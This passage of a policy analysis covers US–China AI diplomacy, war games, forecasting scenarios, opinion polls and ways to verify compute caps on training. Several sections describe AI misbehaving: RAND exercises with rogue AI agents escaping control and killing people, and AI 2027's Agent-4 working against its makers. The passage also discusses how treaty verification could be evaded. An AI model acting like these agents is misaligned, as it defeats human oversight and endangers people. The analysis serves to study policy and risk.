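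That ban would require far more than the Shenzhen understanding, which on Bessent's narrower account still allows autonomous weapons in anything short of a major operation. The United States and China would give up the most under a ban, so they are likely to prefer the weaker promise. The UN could still help later, for example by extending an agreement between them to other countries that build or host large data centres.

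### Views on a larger deal

Chan thinks "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty" for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump is willing to talk at all because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggests that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He points out that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

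The American lead is large enough for Washington to feel safe discussing accidents, but small enough for Beijing to hope that it can win without a deal. A training cap set near today's frontier would require America to give up part of its lead and China to give up the chance of overtaking the United States. If the gap widened, Beijing might become more interested in a cap, but Washington would see less need for one.

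Other analysts set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Fudan University (2026), in a Chinese commentary on the May summit, considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In his speech, Bessent left open the possibility of going further, since he expected the need for "new areas of risk management" to grow with the technology. But none of these sources explains what would persuade either government to go beyond sharing information and accept a limit.

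Leaving chips out of the talks has probably helped so far. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere, and the negotiators did so in September. The talks then continued despite the Nvidia affair, which Trump said he and Xi had not discussed at length, and the American rule on remote access, which Beijing called "economic coercion".

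Keeping chips separate from the talks becomes a problem if the talks turn to limits on training. Inspectors would probably check a compute cap by counting chips, which are also the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for restraint. A deal that leaves out chips can cover accidents, testing methods and the release of models, but not much else.

American politics may change before the two governments reach that point. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Those majorities are too small for Congress to impose a pause against the president's wishes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A treaty also needs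 two-thirds of the Senate, and only the president can negotiate one. An agreed limit on training before January 2029 therefore depends on Trump changing his mind.

Relations were also more strained by early December. On 30 November three parts of the US government warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing accused them of "smearing" its business environment (WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to enter American government networks, including sensitive ones at the CIA and the FBI (The Times of Israel, *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches*, 2026). Unlike the summer's break-ins, this looks like an offence by one country against the other, as in the incident that wrecked the 1960 Paris summit.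 Trump and Xi were still expected to meet in Miami later that month.

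## What war games, scenarios and opinion surveys show

No government is yet publicly known to have had to respond to the theft of a frontier model, so researchers have run war games about such crises and forecasters have written scenarios about them. Pollsters have asked the public whether it would rather slow AI down or stay ahead of China.

### Theft in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team divides its research effort and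 takes up to two other actions, openly or in secret. The facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one side often led in research while the other led in hacking, so the stronger hacker could steal the other side's work. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their hacking strength for defence, but an attack could still succeed on a lucky roll. Many victims did not realise until near the end that they had failed to protect their work.

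When a theft happened on the last turn, some players escalated to cyberattacks or military force, some opened negotiations, and some did nothing. If nobody reacted, both sides could deploy the most advanced AI, and the facilitator rolled separately for the safety of each system. The story ended badly if either system was unsafe. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be only 64 per cent. The facilitators came to see poor security as one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale war late in the race. But they did not count how often each reaction occurred, so the games do not show whether a theft makes talks more likely than an attack.

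Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator told each party how easy cheating would be, given the effort the players had put into verification, and asked it in secret whether it would cheat. Usually at least one team with a large research programme did. Games in which players paused before reaching the most advanced AI still tended to end better. But no team delayed deploying a finished system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. If players will not delay a finished system, they have to agree on a limit well before it is built, when the danger is harder to see.

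The game's design explains some of these results. Every team has a score for hacking strength and can act in secret, which makes theft an obvious move. The designers also made companies outpace governments unless the governments act early, so the finding that governments react too late comes partly from the design.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players representing China in their game took safety at least as seriously as those representing the US government. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. Because the players were mostly Western, the finding is better evidence of how Westerners think the Chinese government would behave than of how it would actually behave. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote about it afterwards. They relied heavily on memory, since they had filled in record forms for only 17 games.

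### How the culprit changes the response

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use players with more government experience. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. At first they knew only that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

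Before they knew who was responsible, the players discussed what they would do about each suspect. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and respond forcefully, which could include moving first to stop China from acting in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and work closely with it at the same time, so they wanted better ways to identify an attacker quickly.

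Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The choice between confrontation and talks, however, depends heavily on who is to blame. All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI to be set up before any crisis. The planned US–China incident channel is close to this.

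Even after an attack by a rogue AI, at least some players in each exercise thought the country would need AI-powered defences and wanted plans for developing them quickly. Smith and colleagues do not include a limit on training in their list of capabilities and plans. However, the exercises focused on managing an emergency, and a government might consider such a limit only once the emergency was over.

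The four groups had 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. One group had only one person from government, while another had only officials. All four groups saw the events in the same order, and none played a version in which China turned out to be the attacker. Their responses to a Chinese attack were therefore plans for a hypothetical case that they never had to act on.

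*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of another RAND exercise, in which players learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it first and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those more worried about the dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

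These players drew opposite conclusions from the same news, depending on what they already feared. A real theft could likewise reinforce officials' existing views. Policy would be more likely to change if a theft convinced someone who had been worried about AI itself that China was the greater danger, or if an accident convinced someone who had been worried about China that AI was.

RAND has also studied other scenarios and non-American players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists more intelligence and counterintelligence work among the capabilities that could help the United States prepare for advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. None of this work shows how Chinese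 officials would respond to an American accusation, which matters most for the prospects of a deal.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of such simulations, far more than the ten runs behind the first two reports. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says its purpose is to prepare for events rather than predict them. The exercises do this well because they show which information and tools officials would lack. They are much weaker as forecasts, since a real president has to consider allies, markets and Congress, and can reject the advisers' recommendation.

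### The theft in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China's theft of an American AI model makes both countries more secretive and more hurried. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one, is trying to catch up. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that greatly speeds up AI research.

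OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, and OpenBrain hurries to build a successor.

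In *AI 2027*, the theft does not lead to a slowdown. One becomes possible only months later, when a whistleblower reveals evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. In one of the story's two endings, the officials and executives overseeing the project then slow down, while in the other they carry on, largely because China's DeepCent is only about two months behind. The theft contributed to that decision by helping China stay close enough to make a pause look dangerous.

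This scenario is a chain of judgements rather than a finding. China must attempt the theft and succeed, Washington must notice and choose to tighten security without stopping development, and the stolen model must speed up Chinese research. If each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following the previous ones, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 33 per cent. The scenario could therefore be the most plausible single story its authors can think of and still be unlikely to happen.

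AI 2027 says that it aims to predict events accurately, not to recommend a course of action. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which made the scenario better informed but did not test it. It also notes that 2027 was the single most likely year in the forecasts behind it at the time, and that the median estimates were somewhat later.

The decision to include only one theft in the scenario was also a close call. One author later called it a toss-up whether China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and said the team chose a single theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could improve security fairly quickly. A researcher who commented on a draft now expects that China would have stolen at least part of a later model. If the scenario had included several thefts, better security would have gained the United States much less time.

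AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives a different reason for the race. China again steals Agent-2, and the White House responds by adding security staff and new requirements at three American companies. The companies comply but keep racing, because any that slowed down would lose to its American competitors. They would have had reason to race even without the theft. If this scenario is closer to the truth, an agreement with China would slow American companies down only if Washington also bound them all to it.

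### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the July break-ins. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly" in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in May that put the share at 71 per cent. After the summer, it was 64 per cent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

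There is no sign in these figures that the break-ins alarmed many more people, but the surveys differ too much to compare closely. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. If those people were excluded, the share choosing "too quickly" would be 75 per cent, and the autumn figure would look like a fall. The way a question is asked can therefore affect the result more than events between surveys.

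A survey that repeats its questions is a better guide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of about 1,300 American adults each, one in February and March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended three days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, so it can't measure the reaction. That round could serve as a baseline if the centre asks the same questions again.

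In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet he continued to reject a slowdown. Broad disapproval puts little pressure on a president if voters care more about other issues. Few Americans in the same poll thought either party had an advantage on AI.

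### Slowing down or beating China

Several polls have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. The table compares four questions from TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and two surveys by the polling firm Change Research described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

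| Poll and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024, 1,040 people | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or the fastest route to being first with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Swartz, March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if US companies become less competitive globally | A majority chose stricter rules |
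| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 chose care |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

In every poll, more respondents chose the cautious option, whether or not the question mentioned China. But the word "careful" makes that option attractive, and in the first question it also came with protection from terrorists. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2024 poll, campaigns for slower development. The April 2026 question is the hardest test of support for caution because it includes the downside of stricter rules. But stricter rules are a much smaller step than a cap on training, and none of these polls asked about a treaty with China.

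The effect of mentioning China is clearer when the same people answer twice. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, the share who favoured developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. It reached 33 per cent, still well short of a majority. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollsters expected. A better test would give the warning to only a random half of the sample, and the same method could test the effect of news of a theft or an escaped agent.

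Many Americans want both caution on AI and a lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults taken on 16–18 September, after the break-ins and just after Amodei's call to slow down. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The preferred course was to slow down, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes by agreeing with Beijing that both countries would slow down.

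Most Americans also don't realise that their country is ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 per cent of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. People who believe China leads may see less to lose from a theft, but may also be less willing to let American companies pause. In the same survey, 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. A president's own supporters may therefore react to an incident differently from the country as a whole.

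### Chinese and American views of international rules

The best comparison of Chinese and American public opinion is a survey experiment from December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

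Across all seven countries, putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal (about 56 per cent against 44 per cent). The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. Americans clearly preferred safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but by too little to rule out chance.

The Chinese and American publics, whose governments would have to agree on a training limit, were the least enthusiastic about international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. China was still among the countries with the most support for regulating AI. The Chinese public might therefore prefer a limit that each government enforced on its own companies to one run by an international body.

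The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, but not training limits or a deal between the US and China. People in China may be reluctant to criticise their government's policy in a survey, and their opinions have less direct influence on policy than American voters' opinions do. Across the seven countries, respondents with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If officials think more like this group, polls of the general public will overstate how ready governments are to slow down.

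American voters may also doubt that China would keep its side of a deal. In the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of respondents, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. A president who wanted such an agreement would therefore have to persuade voters that the United States could catch China cheating.

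## Whether training limits can be checked without giving away secrets

Inspectors could check whether each country was keeping to a training limit, but they might also learn things that an American laboratory or the Chinese government wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. A theft of AI models could worsen the conflict by reminding the victim that a rival might use inspectors' access to steal secrets.

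### Why rivals refuse inspections

Two rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing in advance to the balance of power that an arms race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a country can remove the fear by letting inspectors in. Their model is meant to explain why countries often refuse to do so.

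In the model, one country might secretly arm while another watches it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two countries a total of S by sparing them the costs of arming and conflict, and the watcher can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the other country would be with the new weapons than if the watcher caught and punished it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can hold if

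[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered, multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 0.2, the watcher must detect at least 62.5 per cent of failed attempts. If its spies and satellites can do that by themselves, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors.

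If training limits can't be checked without giving away secrets, inspectors can detect more violations, but they may also see weaknesses that would help their country win a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain point, that country would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to detect violations, but not so much that one country does better by breaking it. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both countries would prefer one to a race.

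Coe and Vaynman test this on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies were enough to check the limits. Limits on armies would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down.

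In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which had mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed in 1987 after American officials devised a narrower check. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing details of other missiles.

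If China or an American laboratory refused inspectors after a theft, the refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. Inspections threatened his own security, because the office that had hidden the programmes also guarded his life and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide.

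These cases fit the model but may have other explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds of missile talks, and he may have wanted a treaty for reasons unrelated to the design of inspections. Vaynman herself argues in a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty from changes of leadership can make arms control possible.

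### What an AI inspector might learn

The conflict could be severe for AI because a model's weights sit in the memory of the chips that an inspector would check, and the training code shows how the developer built the model. Unlike an inspector at a missile factory, this inspector could leave with the finished product by copying the file of weights.

AI chips are also harder to restrict than missiles because ordinary customers use the same chips. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. A training limit has to forbid one use of a data centre while permitting most others, so someone must find out what the chips are being used for.

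Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors and more open societies can each make it easier to check limits without exposing secrets. Neutral inspectors help only if both sides trust them to report cheating and to keep spies out. Permits and newspapers reveal more about data centres in America than in China. During the Cold War, a similar gap in openness with the Soviet Union made Washington the side that wanted inspections. In AI, American laboratories also have more secrets worth stealing, so Washington might want inspectors in China while resisting them at home.

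A theft makes a deal harder in at least two ways. A stolen model could speed up a secret project, which raises λ. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.25 in the example and nothing else changes, the watcher must detect 87 per cent of failed attempts instead of 62.5 per cent. The victim will also expect the rival to exploit any access it gets, so it will accept less openness. If the victim seals its laboratories in response, the rival's spies will see less, so the rival will need inspectors more.

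One reply to the concern that inspections would expose secrets is that good security makes them safer. A laboratory that can stop its own employees from copying model weights can probably stop a visitor too, for example by keeping the weights on an isolated network while inspectors count chips and read power meters. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty similarly limited what inspectors could see. A theft also leaves less to protect, because the thief already has the model.

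This reply is sound for laboratories that have such security, but Anthropic was probably only at about the third of RAND's five levels in 2026. Stronger defences take years to build, so in the months after a theft the damage to trust would probably outweigh their benefit. If the theft persuaded the victim to build them, inspections might later become easier than they would have been without the theft.

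### Finding the chips

Anyone checking a limit on training has to find the chips before they can tell what the chips are doing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden data centres is the first task to fail as a cap gets lower.

New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors at these companies could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would learn about orders and customers, but nothing about the AI models. China's own chip factories would also need inspectors, which would require Beijing's consent.

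Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They think all but about a million of the rest could be traced with further work. Knowing which company owns a chip does not always reveal where it is.

Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it uses some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A single test does not show the limit of what intelligence agencies can do. Concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

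The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to exceed two of the proposed caps. The times assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which is optimistic for the cheater.

| H100s or equivalent | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |
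| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | Two servers | 2 years | 2,000 years |

The lower cap would do more to hold back AI, but it would be much harder to check. A violator could break it in four months with one container, whereas breaking the higher cap within a few years would require a site that satellites have a fair chance of finding.

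### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to do this, three that use technology and three that rely on people. The table also includes methods for finding chips and the use of resident inspectors.

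| Method | What it can detect | What it might give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chips that go missing | Orders and customers | Feasible with the suppliers' cooperation |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Location and size | Usable now for large sites |
| Security features on chips | What each chip computed | Weights and code, if the protection fails | Some features exist, but not secure enough |
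| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Weights, data and code, if the device leaks | Designs |
| Power sensors and reruns | Undeclared or falsely declared computing | Little from sensors, code and data from reruns | Unsolved technical problems |
| Resident inspectors | Changes to equipment, chips in use | Layout, staff and security routines | Precedents in arms control |
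| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation the staff know about | Whatever the person knows | Close to ready, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever the spies can reach | In use, but hard to prove to others |

The idea of keeping records on the chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and an inspector could later compare the snapshot with the developer's account. Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential.

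Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction f of the declared chips were used in a forbidden run and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 5 per cent, examining 60 chips gives a chance of about 95 per cent. This works only if the records are genuine and the list of chips is complete.

Features built into the chips could give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used, but each country would have to trust the supplier. Beijing has little reason to trust a monitoring system designed by an American company, and Washington would have the same doubt about one from Huawei. Nvidia's tracking software does not solve this problem, because inspectors can learn little about a chip's use from its location.

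A network tap, a separate device that intercepts the data passing between chips, reduces the need to trust the chips themselves. Inspectors can compare the intercepted traffic with the work the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway of this kind that both sides would trust to record a cluster's traffic. The design is schematic, and finding undeclared chips would require other methods.

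Inspectors can use power sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then compare that estimate with the total work the operator declared. If the two do not match, the operator must explain the difference. Inspectors can also rerun samples of the declared work on a small trusted cluster to check that the declarations are true.

A small error in this method matters a great deal under a low cap. Suppose the estimate for a data centre with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 5 per cent. The operator could then secretly use 5,000 chips without creating a clear discrepancy. At the speeds in the earlier table, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷.

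Baker and colleagues believe governments could eventually make all six methods work, but expect cheats to be able to get around the technical ones until research advances substantially. Work published since then gives no reason to think it has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that reliable meters on chips, cryptographic proof that a training run was lawful and checks that protect privacy do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Baker and colleagues also recommended pilot programmes and tests by teams trying to defeat the devices, but the results Washington and Beijing had announced by early December 2026 included neither.

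Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A large secret training run would involve many people, and one of them might report it for money or protection. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so this method probably works less well in China than in the United States. Interviews have the same weakness. Intelligence agencies can act without permission, but a government may be unwilling to reveal a source to prove an accusation.

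### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these checks in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would hold back AI development until developers could build superintelligence safely. That might take decades. The main limits are as follows.

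| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| A cluster of more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The cap is well below the current frontier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as much compute as the draft allows, and Grok 3 about 350 times as much. The cap would therefore stop the leading laboratories in both countries from training new models of that size, though they could keep running the models they already had.

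Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match the caps. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare all larger clusters. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search might become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the smallest clusters countries would have to declare.

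Under the draft, a developer must hand over its code and allow supervised access to its data before a monitored training run. It must also provide copies of the model on request, including the finished one. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the treaty's technical body must keep the material secure. Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the plan's risks.

These training runs could reveal only limited information, because they would be small and could use only methods on an approved list. The existing frontier models are more valuable, and they would run on chips that inspectors could physically access at all times. For sensitive sites, the draft allows less access for foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. But this relies on devices that are not ready, and Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms need another two to five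 years.

If no method can verify what certain chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without seeing any code or weights, so this check largely avoids the conflict between openness and secrecy. But switching chips off is very expensive for companies that earn money by running models. Better monitoring devices would help mainly by letting more chips stay on.

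Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that how to enforce a deal matters only once both sides are seriously open to one. But the technical work takes years, so it would have to start before the political will exists.

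### What stolen weights do to a cap

Suppose this treaty is in force and China has a stolen copy of an American model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for a single run. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need about 160 years to train such a model, but China would not need to train it.

The limit on clusters would not reliably prevent China from running the model. If the model has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. The draft allows up to sixteen H100s in an undeclared cluster. These fit in two servers and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could hold a working copy, though they could serve only a few users and could not hold a much larger model.

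A thief could also adapt the model without breaking the rules. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the model uses 100 billion parameters to process a token, further training on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in less than five days. However, training needs several times as much memory as running a model, so the thief might be able to adjust only part of the model.

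The timing of a theft would also change who gains from a cap. A treaty signed before any theft would leave the United States with models that China was not allowed to match. If China had already stolen a model, both countries would have it, and the treaty would preserve China's gain. A theft could therefore make a cap more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States, unless the United States expected its next models to be stolen too.

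Scher and colleagues' main answer is to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because controlling the use of existing models would require more intrusive checks. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement may not hold for long if AI can automate research as soon as Anthropic thinks possible.

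A later treaty would also need to require each country to guard every model above the cap, perhaps to one of RAND's higher security levels. Each country would then secure its models to meet a commitment to its rival as well as to keep the rival out. Checking compliance would be delicate, because an inspector who tests a laboratory's defences learns where they are weak.

### How a cap wears out

Even without theft, a fixed cap becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about 5.7 years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

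One response is to lower the cap every year. After two years at this rate, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³, and the limit of 16 H100s would fall to fewer than two. Inspectors would soon have to look for single computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring ordinary consumers' computers morally undesirable even if it would work.

They propose to restrict research instead. The draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical.

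The monitoring dilemma is worst for research limits. To judge whether a method is new, an inspector must know which methods a laboratory already uses. A developer that wanted permission to use a secret method would have to disclose it to a body that includes its rival. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that people could misuse verification methods, and that research on these methods could help people evade the limits.

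Distillation weakens a cap because the cap counts the compute used to train the new model but not the compute behind the stronger model it imitates. The draft's list of approved methods could address this because it also covers how developers produce training data. But the list applies only to training runs above 10²² FLOP, and a useful amount of distillation can be done below that threshold.

Open weights pose the same problem as stolen ones, except that they are available to everyone. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them public. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and rely on the limit of 10²³ FLOP to prevent large changes to them. This is reasonable for models that are safe as released, but it does not help with a model that is already dangerous.

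Developers can also move their effort to stages that a cap doesn't cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for risky models and reports disagreement about whether they should count later training and the compute used to run a model. Counting both would close the gap, but inspectors would then have to watch how customers use a model as well as how its developer trains it.

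A higher cap would delay some of these problems. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Grok 3's estimated training compute. If methods kept improving at the same rate, governments would have to lower that cap to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Until the last few of those years, anyone breaking the cap would need a large data centre. But both countries would have to accept more capable models than the lower cap would allow.
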